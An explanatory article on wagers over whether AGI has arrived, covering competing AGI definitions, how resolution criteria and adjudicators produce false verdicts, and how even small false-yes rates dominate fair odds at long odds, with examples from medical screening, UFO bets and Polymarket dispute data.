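# Bets on whether AGI has arrived: how verdicts go wrong and what that does to the odds

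## What is a bet on AGI's arrival, and where can its verdict go wrong?

In a bet on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a sceptic pays a believer if an AI system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities exists by an agreed date, and the believer pays if not. People make these bets with friends, public opponents and strangers on online markets, sometimes for profit and sometimes to back a stated opinion with money.

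A bet on a football match is easy to settle because everyone can see the score. AGI has no such score, so the parties to a bet on its arrival write down resolution criteria, which are the conditions for a yes or a no, and leave the decision to an adjudicator. The adjudicator can be a friend, a panel of experts, a company, a vote or a computer program. Its final decision is the verdict, which determines who gets paid even if it is wrong.

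### Odds and what they imply

Odds compare what the two sides risk. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a wager on a neighbouring question, whether AI will make the American economy take off. The yes side wins if real GDP per person rises at least 15% above its earlier peak within a year, at any point up to the end of 2033. Three people, among them the philosopher William MacAskill, staked $60,000 on yes. The economist Benjamin Moll and a second sceptic, Andrew Ho, staked $240,000 on no. Those are odds of 4 to 1, and to get a probability from them one divides the yes side's stake by the whole pot:

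$$\frac{60{,}000}{60{,}000 + 240{,}000} = 20\%$$

At 4-to-1 odds, the bet breaks even if yes has a 20% chance of winning. For each $1 risked, the yes side wins $4 with probability $p$ and loses $1 with probability $1-p$, so it breaks even when $4p = 1-p$, or $p = 1/5$. Anyone who cares only about average winnings and trusts the verdict should want the yes side if they think yes is likelier than that, and the no side if they think it is less likely.

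Odds of $k$ to 1 against an event imply a probability of $1/(k+1)$. Even odds give 50%, 100 to 1 gives just under 1%, and 1,000 to 1 gives about 0.1%. If an adjudicator makes a mistake in one of every hundred bets, then at 1,000 to 1 the chance of a mistake is about ten times the probability the bettors are arguing about.

The probability implied by a bet's odds depends on which side has the larger stake. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, describe their 10 to 1 bet on whether AI will manage eight of ten hard tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage gives $20,000 to charity if AI falls short, and Marcus gives $2,000 if it does not. The implied probability of yes is therefore 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. A reader who assumed that Marcus had the larger stake would get 9%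 instead.

### The forms such bets take

The simplest bet is an agreement between two people by email. In *Long Term Bets*, the blogger jefftk says he makes most of his bets this way, with people he trusts to pay. For larger sums or people he trusts less, he describes a joint investment account that goes to the winner, though this locks up the money for years. The growth bettors, with $300,000 at stake between them, chose to rely on reputation and put nothing in escrow.

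Winning a private bet that AGI will arrive is no use to a believer who expects money to be worth little afterwards, or expects nobody to be around to collect it. A loan can get round this. Suppose the sceptic gives the believer $1,000 today, and the believer repays $1,100 in 2030 if there is still no AGI. Leaving interest and inflation aside, the sceptic risks $1,000 to gain $100, so the implied probability of AGI is 100/1,100, or about 9%. The believer can use the money while it still matters to him. But the sceptic has to trust him to repay it years later, and somebody must still decide in 2030 whether the debt is due.

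Long Bets, a project of the nonprofit Long Now Foundation, handles collection for the bettors. According to Business Insider, the foundation adjudicates the bets and makes sure the proceeds reach the right charity. *Long bets by confidence level* explains that both sides stake the same amount, at least $200 each, and that the winner's charity receives the stakes plus half the investment income. Because the stakes are equal, the odds are even. Someone who gives AGI a 5% chance and someone who gives it 45% would therefore both take the sceptic's side, and the terms would not show the difference between them.

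On a real-money market such as Polymarket, traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 on a yes verdict. A price of 20 cents implies a 20% probability, the same as odds of 4 to 1. The traders do not know one another, so the market needs a formal procedure for deciding what happened. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) separates this procedure into stages. A request first goes to an "oracle", the mechanism that reports outcomes to the software holding the money. Someone then proposes an answer, which others may dispute. The contract settles and pays out only after these stages.

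Finally, two bettors can agree to follow the verdict on a question at Metaculus, a forecasting site where users submit probabilities and build up a record of accuracy. The bettors don't need to be users themselves. They don't have to write their own terms, but they are committed to someone else's wording and to any later change in it.

### What the parties might mean by "AGI"

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term "AGI" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's work, coined it again in 2001. Legg co-wrote the 2026 paper with Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, and they still find no clear framework for measuring progress towards AGI.

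There are many definitions of AGI, though. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead requires AGI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It splits human cognition into ten abilities, from general knowledge to long-term memory storage, gives each 10% of the score, and reserves the name AGI for systems that score 100%. The paper describes this as a measure of human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI.

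A system could meet either definition without meeting the other. It might take over most paid work but be unable to form lasting memories, which would satisfy the charter but cap its score at 90%. Another system might match an educated adult on all ten abilities but still replace few surgeons or tax lawyers, because their work requires a great deal of knowledge that an educated adult doesn't have.

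A third definition is easier to meet. In a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) require the flexible, general competence that individual humans show. They don't require perfection or mastery of every field, since no human has either. According to Johnson's article for the University of California, they conclude that current large language models are already AGI by that standard.

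Hendrycks and colleagues give GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, a score of 57%, with zero for long-term memory storage, so it fails their definition by a wide margin. Chen and colleagues make their claim about current language models as a class. Johnson's account does not mention GPT-5, but a class of leading models in early 2026 would presumably include it. If so, GPT-5 meets one published definition and fails another, and both groups could still be right about what it can do. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus replies that Chen and colleagues' claim depends on redefining what AGI has historically meant. Chen and colleagues, for their part, complain that industry expects a level of reliability and profitability from machines that nobody requires of a person before calling them intelligent.

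The history of the term doesn't settle which side is changing the definition of AGI. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, observes that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compared definitions more systematically by testing them against the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on levels of capability, psychological testing or the efficiency of learning new skills. Economic definitions could not be applied without evidence about replaced labour. A single author chose the definitions and scored them on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual scores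 deserve some caution, but the disagreement between definitions hardly depends on them.

Aguilera Briones also draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who held that competent users keep disputing some concepts because applying them partly involves praising or ranking. "Intelligence" seems to be one of these concepts. If so, better evidence about what machines can do will not settle the argument by itself, and bettors who leave the meaning open, hoping it will be obvious by the deadline, will probably be disappointed.

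### From the world to the payout

The intended event is what both parties meant by "AGI has arrived" when they made the bet. Several steps connect that event to the payment. The event happens or fails to happen, and this leaves evidence. The criteria determine which evidence counts and for what. The adjudicator then compares the evidence with the criteria and issues a verdict. An error at any step can send the money to the wrong side.

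There are two ways for it to go wrong. A false yes is a yes verdict when the intended event has not happened, and it pays the believer by mistake. A false no is a no verdict when the event has happened, and it pays the sceptic by mistake. Their rates are

$$\alpha = P(\text{yes verdict} \mid \text{event has not happened}), \qquad \beta = P(\text{no verdict} \mid \text{event has happened})$$

Each rate is conditional on whether AGI has in fact arrived. The false yes rate, for example, is the probability of a yes verdict when AGI has not arrived. It differs from the share of yes verdicts that are wrong, which also depends on how likely AGI was to have arrived in the first place.

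A verdict can go wrong, first, because its evidence goes missing. The growth bet relies on a single series from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, and under its terms the matter goes to a neutral arbiter if the bureau abandons the series. A bet that relies on one AI benchmark could likewise lose its evidence if the benchmark's maintainers retire it. Evidence can also be wrong. Burnell and colleagues warn that a system's score is unlikely to indicate general intelligence if the system has already seen the test questions or their solutions.

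Evidence can also come late. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* describes this problem in motor racing, where early results appear immediately but protests and penalties can change them, so a trader who proposes an answer too soon may be relying on a result that won't stand. The growth bettors agreed in advance to wait for the bureau's third estimate if measured growth lands between 14.5% and 15.5%, and not to reopen the bet for revisions once they have settled. The problem is worse for AGI, because a laboratory could finish a qualifying system in December and show it to nobody until March. If the bet's deadline was 31 December and the adjudicator ruled in January, the verdict would be a false no even if the adjudicator was careful.

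Even with perfect evidence, the criteria can fail because of a proxy gap, the difference between what they measure and the intended event. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* gives an example. The two parties staked $5,000 against $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026. They defined a crash as at least two of three revenues being below set figures: OpenAI's annual revenue, Anthropic's annual revenue, and Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue. They concede that good criteria were hard to find. If share prices halved while all three revenues stayed above those figures, most people would call it a crash, but the verdict would be no.

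The growth bettors found two such gaps before they signed. An economy recovering from a deep recession could grow 15% in a year with no help from AI, which would have given a false yes, so they measure growth from the previous peak. If official statistics ever counted AI systems as part of the population, measured output per head would fall and could give a false no, so they count only humans.

Ambiguity is a different fault, in which the wording lets competent readers reach different verdicts on the same facts. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of a cultured animal product for less than $100. As the date approached, it was unclear how to settle the bet. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* lists "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" as the words that caused the trouble. The parties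 needed an arbiter to clarify the question as well as answer it. Those are ordinary words, and "general intelligence" is less clear than any of them, so it can certainly cause the same problem in a bet on AGI.

Careful drafting reduces ambiguity but doesn't eliminate it. Metaculus moderators review questions before publishing them, but many still turn out ambiguous, according to *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*. Making a question clearer can also create a proxy gap. Metaculus rejects "When will the United States collapse?" and prefers a question about the country's future score in a named report on political freedom. That score is clear, but a country could lose many points without collapsing.

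Criteria can also change while the bet is running. The creator of *In what year will we have AGI*, a question on the prediction site Manifold, tells traders that a system will not count until it meets explicit criteria "which we need to continue to pin down". Early and late buyers are therefore betting on different criteria. A definition borrowed from a company can change too. OpenAI's charter dates from 2018, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the company's new principles focus less on a future AGI and more on present concerns. The parties to a bet on "AGI as OpenAI understands it" are left to argue over which year's understanding they meant.

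Finally, the adjudicator can simply make an error. A rough way to tell error from ambiguity is to give the same facts and wording to several competent people with no stake in the result. If they disagree with each other, the wording is ambiguous. If they agree with each other but the adjudicator ruled the other way, the adjudicator made an error. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) sorts the errors of AI adjudicators into five types: failing to find the relevant evidence, confusing dates, inventing facts, several models making the same mistake because they share a bias, and one model persuading the others to accept its mistake. Human panels can presumably make all five. A second adjudicator can catch an error such as a confused date, but may only add another opinion when the wording is ambiguous.

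An adjudicator may also want a particular answer. The man who wrote the Manifold question bets in the market he will settle. He says so openly, promises to be fair, and offers to let others make the final decision if it comes down to judgement. Metaculus' *Question writing* is stricter and allows only the site's administrators to resolve a question, never the person who wrote it. Companies have similar but larger interests. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). An adjudicator with an interest can still reach the right verdict, but any wrong verdicts are likely to favour that interest.

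### If the word is vague, can a verdict be wrong at all?

Someone might object that if "AGI" has no settled meaning, no fact determines whether it has arrived, so neither a yes nor a no verdict can be mistaken. An expert in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree* comes close to this position. She does not accept that OpenAI's new model Astra is AGI, because she sees no sufficiently stable definition to judge it against.

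The objection fails because a bet is an agreement between particular people, so a verdict is judged against what they meant by the word, whatever its true meaning. Suppose both parties meant a system that a firm could use in place of any remote office worker. Whether such a system exists on the agreed date is a question of fact, however philosophers and companies use the term, though answering it may take a lot of work. If no such system exists and the adjudicator rules yes, the verdict is a false yes.

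The objection succeeds where the parties meant different things. Suppose the sceptic meant AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it, and the believer meant a score of 100% on the test of Hendrycks and colleagues. At the deadline, a system scores 100% but has displaced hardly any workers, so the believer's event has happened and the sceptic's has not. Because they never agreed on an event that covers this outcome, neither verdict is correct, and neither $\alpha$ nor $\beta$ applies. There would have been a correct verdict if the best system had met both standards ("yes") or neither ("no"). GPT-5 is roughly in the disputed position between two other standards, since it meets that of Chen and colleagues but not that of Hendrycks and colleagues.

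In such cases the parties can agree to void the bet, so that neither side wins and both take their stakes back. This is the natural outcome when there was no common bet to win. But it is a mistake for an adjudicator to void a bet to get out of answering a hard but answerable question, because a party whose event did occur then loses the winnings, just as with a false verdict.

This answer is hardest to apply to markets. Two friends can check their old messages to see what they meant, but thousands of traders who never spoke to each other share only a title and some rules. The closest they have to an intended event is what most of them took the text to mean. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes a Polymarket contract on whether US forces would enter Iran. After an American rescue operation involving an F-15E fighter, the price of yes fell close to zero, on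 a broad consensus that a rescue did not count as forces "entering" the country. The oracle then returned yes. If the traders' common reading is the standard, that was a false yes. But they may only have been guessing how the oracle would rule, in which case the price was a failed prediction and is little evidence of what anyone thought the words meant.

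## Why does a 1% error matter so much at 1,000 to 1?

A bet pays out according to the verdict, so a bettor weighing the odds needs the probability of a yes verdict rather than the probability that AGI has arrived. The two probabilities are close when AGI is about as likely as not, but they can differ by a factor of fifty when AGI is very unlikely.

Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 1 in 5,000 (0.02%) chance that AGI will exist by the end of 2034. One sceptic published that figure as an upper limit in November 2025, having earlier said 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that the adjudicator of the sceptic's bet has a false yes rate of 1% and a false no rate of 10%, both chosen only for illustration.

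### The probability of a yes verdict

Write $p$ for the probability that the intended event happens and $q$ for the probability of a yes verdict. Leaving void bets aside, the adjudicator can reach a yes in two ways. Either AGI arrives (probability $p$) and the adjudicator recognises it (probability $1-\beta$), or AGI does not arrive (probability $1-p$) and the adjudicator rules yes anyway (probability $\alpha$). Only one of these can happen, so the probabilities add:

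$$q = p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha$$

With the sceptic's numbers,

$$q = 0.0002 \times 0.9 + 0.9998 \times 0.01 = 0.00018 + 0.009998 \approx 1.02\%$$

Almost all of that comes from the second term, the chance of a false yes. Fair odds, at which neither side expects to gain, are $(1-q)/q$ to 1. For this sceptic, they would be 4,999 to 1 if every verdict were right, but with the errors they are about 97 to 1.

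Rearranging the formula shows why:

$$q = \alpha + p(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

As $p$ approaches zero, the second term disappears and $q$ approaches $\alpha$. The second term can't be negative, provided the adjudicator is more likely to rule yes when AGI has arrived than when it hasn't. So $q$ never falls below $\alpha$, and fair odds never exceed $1/\alpha - 1$ to 1. If the false yes rate is 1%, no one can safely offer odds much longer than 100 to 1, even someone who is certain that AGI is impossible.

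The table gives $q$ for several values of $p$ and $\alpha$, with $\beta$ at 10% throughout.

| Probability of AGI ($p$) | Fair odds, no errors | $q$ at $\alpha$ = 0.1% | $q$ at $\alpha$ = 1% | $q$ at $\alpha$ = 5% | Fair odds at $\alpha$ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 45.1% | 45.5% | 47.5% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 10% | 9 to 1 | 9.09% | 9.90% | 13.5% | 9.1 to 1 |
| 1% | 99 to 1 | 1.00% | 1.89% | 5.85% | 52 to 1 |
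| 0.1% | 999 to 1 | 0.19% | 1.09% | 5.09% | 91 to 1 |
| 0.02% | 4,999 to 1 | 0.12% | 1.02% | 5.02% | 97 to 1 |

In the 10% row, with $\alpha$ at 1%, false yeses and false noes nearly cancel. In the bottom rows, the true answer is so rarely yes that false noes barely lower $q$, so the errors push it almost entirely upwards.

The last column also shows that the sceptic's exact opinion matters little. If verdicts are always right, moving from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000 makes the fair odds five times longer. With a 1% false yes rate, the same move only takes the fair odds from 91 to 1 to 97 to 1. Even if the sceptic put the chance of AGI at 1 in 135,000, about the chance of a person being struck by lightning in the next nine years, the fair odds would be 99 to 1.

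### Why the same error is harmless at even odds

If we ignore false no verdicts for now, we can compare two bets, each with $1,000 at risk. In the first, a sceptic who thinks AGI is 50% likely stands to win $1,000, and would expect to break even with perfect verdicts. A 1% false yes rate raises $q$ from 50% to 50.5%, which produces an expected loss of $10. In the second, the 1-in-5,000 sceptic stands to win $1, and the same error rate also lowers the expected result by about $10.

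The error costs about $10 in both bets, but the prize is $1,000 at even odds and $1 at 1,000 to 1. Someone betting at even odds can make up the $10 by being slightly better informed about AI than the opponent, but the sceptic at 1,000 to 1 can't, because being completely right about AI earns only a dollar.

With the 10% false no rate back in, the sceptic at 1,000 to 1 expects

$$(1-q)\times \$1 - q \times \$1{,}000 \approx \$0.99 - \$10.18 = -\$9.19$$

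With perfect verdicts the expected result would have been a gain of $0.80.

To break even, the sceptic needs $q$ to be no more than 1/1,001. Solving the formula for $\alpha$ gives a limit of about 0.08%, or one false yes in roughly 1,200 cases where AGI has not arrived. The same sceptic could tolerate 0.97% at 100 to 1 and about 9% at 10 to 1. At 4,900 to 1, almost any chance of a false yes would be too much.

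Market prices also show how a small error in probability becomes a large one in money when the price is low enough. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) compares prices on Polymarket with how often contracts paid. The largest gaps were in the middle of the range, where contracts bought at around 35 cents paid nearly six percentage points less often than their prices implied. For the cheapest contracts, the pooled gap was only 0.23 points. But at a price of one cent, a 0.23-point gap would cost the buyer 23% of the stake, while the six-point gap at 35 cents costs about a sixth. The study compares prices with payouts, so it treats every verdict as correct and doesn't measure $\alpha$.

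### Who gains

The believer gains what the sceptic loses. At 1,000 to 1, with the error rates above, someone staking $1 on yes expects to make $9.19. Even someone who agrees with the sceptic that AGI has a 1 in 5,000 chance should take the believer's side if they think $\alpha$ is 1%. A sceptic who offers very long odds to strangers will therefore attract people who are betting that the adjudicator will make a mistake.

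*Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that in markets where holders of a digital token vote on disputed outcomes, the price partly reflects how traders expect the vote to go. A casual reader who takes the price as the probability of the event will miss this. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces major credibility crisis after whales forced a "YES" UFO vote* describes an apparent case, a $16 million contract on whether the Trump administration would declassify UFO files in 2025. Traders bought yes at 99 to 99.9 cents shortly before the contract settled as yes, although the administration had released no documents. Whether that was a false yes depends partly on whether declassifying a file means publishing it. Either way, people who paid 99.9 cents were betting at 999 to 1 on what the voters would do.

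A yes verdict would also tell our sceptic very little about AGI. The probability that AGI has really arrived, given only that the adjudicator ruled yes, is the true yes part of $q$ divided by the whole:

$$\frac{p(1-\beta)}{q} = \frac{0.00018}{0.010178} \approx 1.8\%$$

By the sceptic's own numbers, more than 98% of lost bets would be the result of a mistaken verdict. A sceptic who has just lost has a motive to believe this, and the figure depends on the original 0.02% estimate being reasonable.

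The error works the other way for someone who is almost certain of AGI. Suppose a believer gives 99.98% to AGI existing by the deadline and offers $1,000 against $1 that the verdict will be yes. The believer loses if the verdict is no, which has a probability close to $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 10%, the believer's expected loss is $99, and fair odds on a yes verdict would be only 9 to 1. People who think that AGI is already here, as OpenAI's president said he did in September 2026, should therefore worry about adjudicators who are slow to admit it, and hardly at all about adjudicators who are too generous.

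### The same formula in medicine

Epidemiologists have used this formula for decades, with a disease in place of AGI and a test in place of the adjudicator. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease. Their correction solves the formula for $p$:

$$p = \frac{q-\alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta}$$

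In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues apply the estimator to rapid HIV tests among pregnant women in East Africa. Twelve of 225 women, or 5.3%, tested positive. The test had a false positive rate of about 3%, and the corrected estimate of HIV prevalence was 2.4%. On those figures, more than half the positive results were false, even though most people would call the test accurate.

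The example also shows that $\alpha$ is hard to estimate. The 3% came from a validation sample with only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. Largely because that sample was so small, the corrected estimate of 2.4% has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with almost no infection. Estimating $\alpha$ is even harder for an AGI bet, because nobody can test the adjudicator on a sample of worlds without AGI and count its mistakes.

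A trader can also apply the correction to a market price. If yes costs 2 cents and the trader thinks $\alpha$ is 1% and $\beta$ is 10%, the price implies a probability of AGI of about 1.1%. If yes costs 0.8 cents, the formula gives a negative probability. Edwards and colleagues explain that an impossible answer like this means the assumed error rates do not fit the data. Here it would mean that other traders expect fewer false yes verdicts than this one does, or that the price is off for some other reason, such as the cost of tying up money to bet on no.

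*Analysis of the specificity of a COVID-19 antigen test*, a study of mass testing in Slovakia, suggests a way to put a ceiling on $\alpha$ without knowing the truth in each case. It assumes the worst case, that every positive result was false. Since the share of positives can't be lower than the false positive rate, the places with the lowest share put a ceiling on that rate. A bettor could do the same with an adjudicator's record on events that almost nobody expected, counting every yes as false. Getting the ceiling down to the 0.08% our sceptic needs, with 95% confidence, would take about 3,700 such verdicts without a single yes. Far fewer AGI bets have been settled, and verdicts on other long shots would only help if they were as easy to get wrong as verdicts on AGI.

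### When nobody knows the error rate

A bettor who is uncertain about $\alpha$ can use its average value in the formula. The formula for $q$ is linear in $\alpha$, so if $p$ and $\beta$ stay fixed, averaging $q$ over the possible values of $\alpha$ gives the same result as calculating $q$ from the average $\alpha$.

Uncertainty about the adjudicator's error rate often hurts the sceptic, and at 1,000 to 1, being fairly confident in the adjudicator is not enough. Suppose a sceptic is 90% sure that the adjudicator is excellent, with a false yes rate of 0.01%, but sees a 10% chance that it is careless, with a rate of 5%. At the likelier rate, the sceptic's bet has an expected gain of 72 cents. But the average rate is about 0.51%, nearly all of it from the 10% chance of a careless adjudicator. At that rate, the bet has an expected loss of $4.27, and fair odds fall to about 189 to 1.

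Antibody surveys early in the COVID-19 pandemic had the same problem. For a study in Santa Clara County, California, *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* uses an estimated false positive rate of 0.5%, with a plausible range from 0.2% to 1.2%. At a prevalence of 1.2%, one of the survey's revised estimates, about 83% of positive results would be real if the false positive rate were 0.2%, but only about 45% if it were 1.2%. The prevalence was also uncertain, and with both uncertainties included, the share of positive results that were real could be almost anything.

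### Near misses

So far $\alpha$ has been a fixed property of the adjudicator, like the error rate of a test kit. This is the weakest part of the model. Nobody would have ruled in 2005 that AGI had arrived, however careless they were, because no system came anywhere near it. A false yes usually needs a near miss, meaning a system impressive enough that somebody could sincerely call it AGI. Roughly, then,

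$$\alpha \approx P(\text{near miss} \mid \text{no AGI}) \times P(\text{yes verdict} \mid \text{near miss})$$

This leaves out the small chance of a yes verdict without a near miss, such as from a clerical mistake. A 20% chance of a near miss, times a 5% chance that it is then called AGI, would give the 1% in the running example.

Two sceptics can agree on $p$ and still need different odds. Suppose both give AGI a 0.02% chance of arriving by 2034. The first expects progress to stall soon and puts the chance of a near miss at 2%. The second expects AI systems to get very good at nearly everything while still lacking something essential, and puts it at 80%. If adjudicators call 5% of near misses AGI, $\alpha$ is 0.1% for the first sceptic and 4% for the second, so their fair odds are about 850 to 1 and 24 to 1 respectively.

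By late 2026 the near miss has arguably happened. Chen and colleagues say that current language models are AGI, and others dispute it. If a bet's wording allows that argument, the first factor is close to 1 and $\alpha$ is the chance that the adjudicator agrees with Chen and colleagues. If that chance is 5%, our sceptic's fair odds would be 19 to 1.

A longer bet also gives the adjudicator more chances to rule yes by mistake. When the bet is on whether AGI will arrive *by* a date, a yes verdict usually settles it, but the adjudicator can revisit a "not yet" when the next impressive system appears. If eight near misses come along before the deadline and each has an independent 1% chance of fooling the adjudicator, the chance of at least one false yes is 7.7%. The extra time also gives the adjudicator more chances to correct a wrong "not yet".

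### Doubt about the sceptic's own number

Another reason to distrust 1 in 5,000 is that the argument behind it could be flawed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) point out in *Probing the improbable* that an expert's calculated probability of a disaster holds only if the theory, the model and the arithmetic are sound. If the chance of a flaw in any of these is much larger than the calculated probability, the calculation is a poor guide. Their test case was the estimated risk of a catastrophe at the Large Hadron Collider.

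Suppose our sceptic admits a 2% chance that the case against AGI is badly flawed, and would give AGI a 5% chance if it were. Then

$$p = 0.98 \times 0.0002 + 0.02 \times 0.05 \approx 0.12\%$$

which is six times the original figure. Even with a perfect adjudicator, the 1,000 to 1 bet now loses about 20 cents on average.

A flawed argument is a different problem from a false yes, although the calculations are similar. A sceptic whose argument was flawed loses fairly if AGI arrives, and better wording would not have helped, whereas a false yes makes the sceptic lose despite being right. Both risks add to $q$. Putting the new $p$ into the running example raises $q$ from 1.02% to 1.11%, so with a 1% false yes rate the adjudicator is still the bigger worry.

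### What bettors on UFOs did about it

Bets at these odds are rare, but there was a run of them on UFOs. In June 2023 David Grusch, a former American intelligence official, claimed that the US government was holding craft of non-human origin. Users of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, offered long odds against his claim in the thread *Intelligence Officials Say U.S. Has Retrieved Craft*. One offered odds implying 99% confidence, saying that the costs and risks of such a bet far outweighed the under 1% chance of losing it. Another offered 100 to 1 on a bet that would resolve yes if the forecasters on Metaculus, or a reasonable market on Manifold, ever went above 50%.

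A pseudonymous user called RatsWrongAboutUAP then offered to take the believer's side against anyone. He paid his stake immediately, and the sceptics would owe him the larger sum only if he won within five years. According to a participant in *Yet More UFO Betting*, a later thread, at least five people accepted at 50 to 1. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, accepted at 150 to 1, risking $150,000 to win $1,000.

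RatsWrongAboutUAP would win if the forum's users came to think it more likely than not that something beyond ordinary science explained at least one UFO case. Several people noticed that this could happen without any aliens. Yudkowsky limited his bet to UFOs seen before 19 July 2023, so that he would not have to pay for strange aircraft designed later by a secret AI project. Another bettor ruled out technology made by AGI. A third wanted a philosophical argument for living in a simulation to count only if the simulation had something to do with the UFOs. An archaeologist warned that one of the listed explanations, "leftovers of an ancient civilization", might be met by an ordinary excavation. The bettors dealt with these near misses by excluding them one at a time.

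One user also worried that a bad headline could push everyone above 50% for a day and settle the bet. The reply was that a well-calibrated person who starts below 0.5% should expect less than a 1% chance of ever going above 50%, since otherwise 0.5% was too low. That is correct, and it makes a sceptic's own considered opinion quite a good way to settle the bet, because by the sceptic's own estimate the chance of a false yes can't exceed $p$. But false yeses can still double $q$, in this case from 0.5% to 1%. The break-even point at 150 to 1 is 0.66%, so a bet that looks good to a sceptic at 0.5% could in the worst case lose money on average. RatsWrongAboutUAP agreed to allow a month for things to settle before anyone had to pay.

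As far as the threads show, nobody has had to use these precautions yet, and the original bets run until 2028. The terms are mostly meant to prevent a wrongful verdict and do little to remedy one. One would-be bettor, though, promised to return the stake if the two sides could not agree about the evidence, in effect voiding the bet. *Another UFO Bet*, a later offer at 75 to 1, uses the rules that Yudkowsky accepted to settle any ambiguity.

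Other problems also keep the odds short. A commenter in *Yet More UFO Betting* objected to locking up $75,000 for three years to gain $1,000, a return of less than half a percent a year. Another expected most of the sceptics to be unwilling or unable to pay, which for the believer is as bad as a false no. In *UFO As Aliens Odds, Spending*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson reports a poll in which the median estimate of the chance that some UFOs are aliens was roughly 1 in 100,000. The longest odds he could find on anything similar were about 150 to 1. False yes verdicts and these other problems could each explain part of that difference, but the odds alone don't show how much.

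In 2021 Hanson paid his friend and fellow economist Bryan Caplan $10, and Caplan agreed to pay him $10,000, rising by 5% a year, if Caplan ever became convinced that aliens had visited Earth during their lifetimes. Econlib's *Alien Bet* (2021) gives the terms. The odds are 1,000 to 1, and Caplan, the sceptic, is the judge. He pays only if he is persuaded himself, so he runs little risk of losing because someone wrongly concludes that aliens have come. Hanson runs the opposite risk, that aliens have come and Caplan never admits it, but at these odds he can accept a high chance of that. If Hanson gives aliens a 1% chance, he breaks even as long as Caplan would accept the truth one time in ten. He still has to trust Caplan to admit changing his mind when it would cost him $10,000. Caplan says Hanson was willing to take such a bet because they are best friends.

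## How often do adjudicators get it wrong?

The 1% false yes rate in the running example was an assumption, and too few AGI bets have come due for anyone to measure the real rate. The best substitute is data from Polymarket, which has settled about two million questions through the same procedure. Each challenge to a proposed verdict leaves a public record on a blockchain, so researchers can count challenges quite precisely, though mistakes are much harder to count.

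### How Polymarket reaches a verdict

Once an event is over or a deadline has passed, someone proposes an answer through UMA, the blockchain protocol that Polymarket uses as its oracle, and puts up a bond. Anyone can challenge the answer during a set period, typically two hours to two days. If nobody does, it automatically becomes the verdict. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes this principle as assuming honesty first. Only the few answers that somebody contests go through the slow and expensive part of the procedure.

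On most versions of Polymarket's software, a first challenge restarts the process, and someone has to propose an answer again. If that replacement proposal is also challenged, the question can go to holders of UMA's digital token, who vote in proportion to the tokens they have staked. Nechepurenko counted 1,604 challenges up to the end of November 2025. Only 253 were to replacement proposals, so most challenges never reached a vote. After a second challenge, the median wait for a settlement was roughly three to four days.

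The voters submit their answers secretly and reveal them later, and the protocol fines those whose answers differ from the winning one. A voter who thinks the majority will misread the rules can therefore expect to lose money by voting for the correct reading.

A voter may also own the contract in question. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Tarun Kota explains that UMA's intended defence is that buying enough tokens to control a vote should cost more than an attacker could win. This defence is weaker if the interested voters already have the tokens, or if few others vote. Wen and colleagues warn that concentrated voting power or low participation could let a small group decide outcomes. The blockchain alone can't show how often this happens, because an address doesn't reveal its owner and one person can own several.

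The people who propose answers are also a small group. On the newest version of the software that Nechepurenko studied, one address made 66% of the proposals in September 2025 and the top five made 85%. Challenges were less concentrated, with 39 addresses making the 64 filed in November. If the main proposers misread a question, the verdict will be wrong unless someone else notices in time and risks a bond to challenge it.

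### How often people challenge a verdict

Three studies have counted disputes on Polymarket. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) counted the markets that had at least one dispute. Nechepurenko compared the number of disputes with the number of proposed answers, and *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison over a longer period.

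| Study | Period | Disputes | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nechepurenko | To 30 November 2025 | 1,604 | 159,447 proposed answers | 1.01% |
| Mahrous and Di Pietro | Markets created January 2023 to May 2026 | 1,634 markets | 529,408 markets | 0.31% |
| Jia and colleagues | To 1 September 2026 | 4,334 | 2,123,464 proposed answers | 0.20% |

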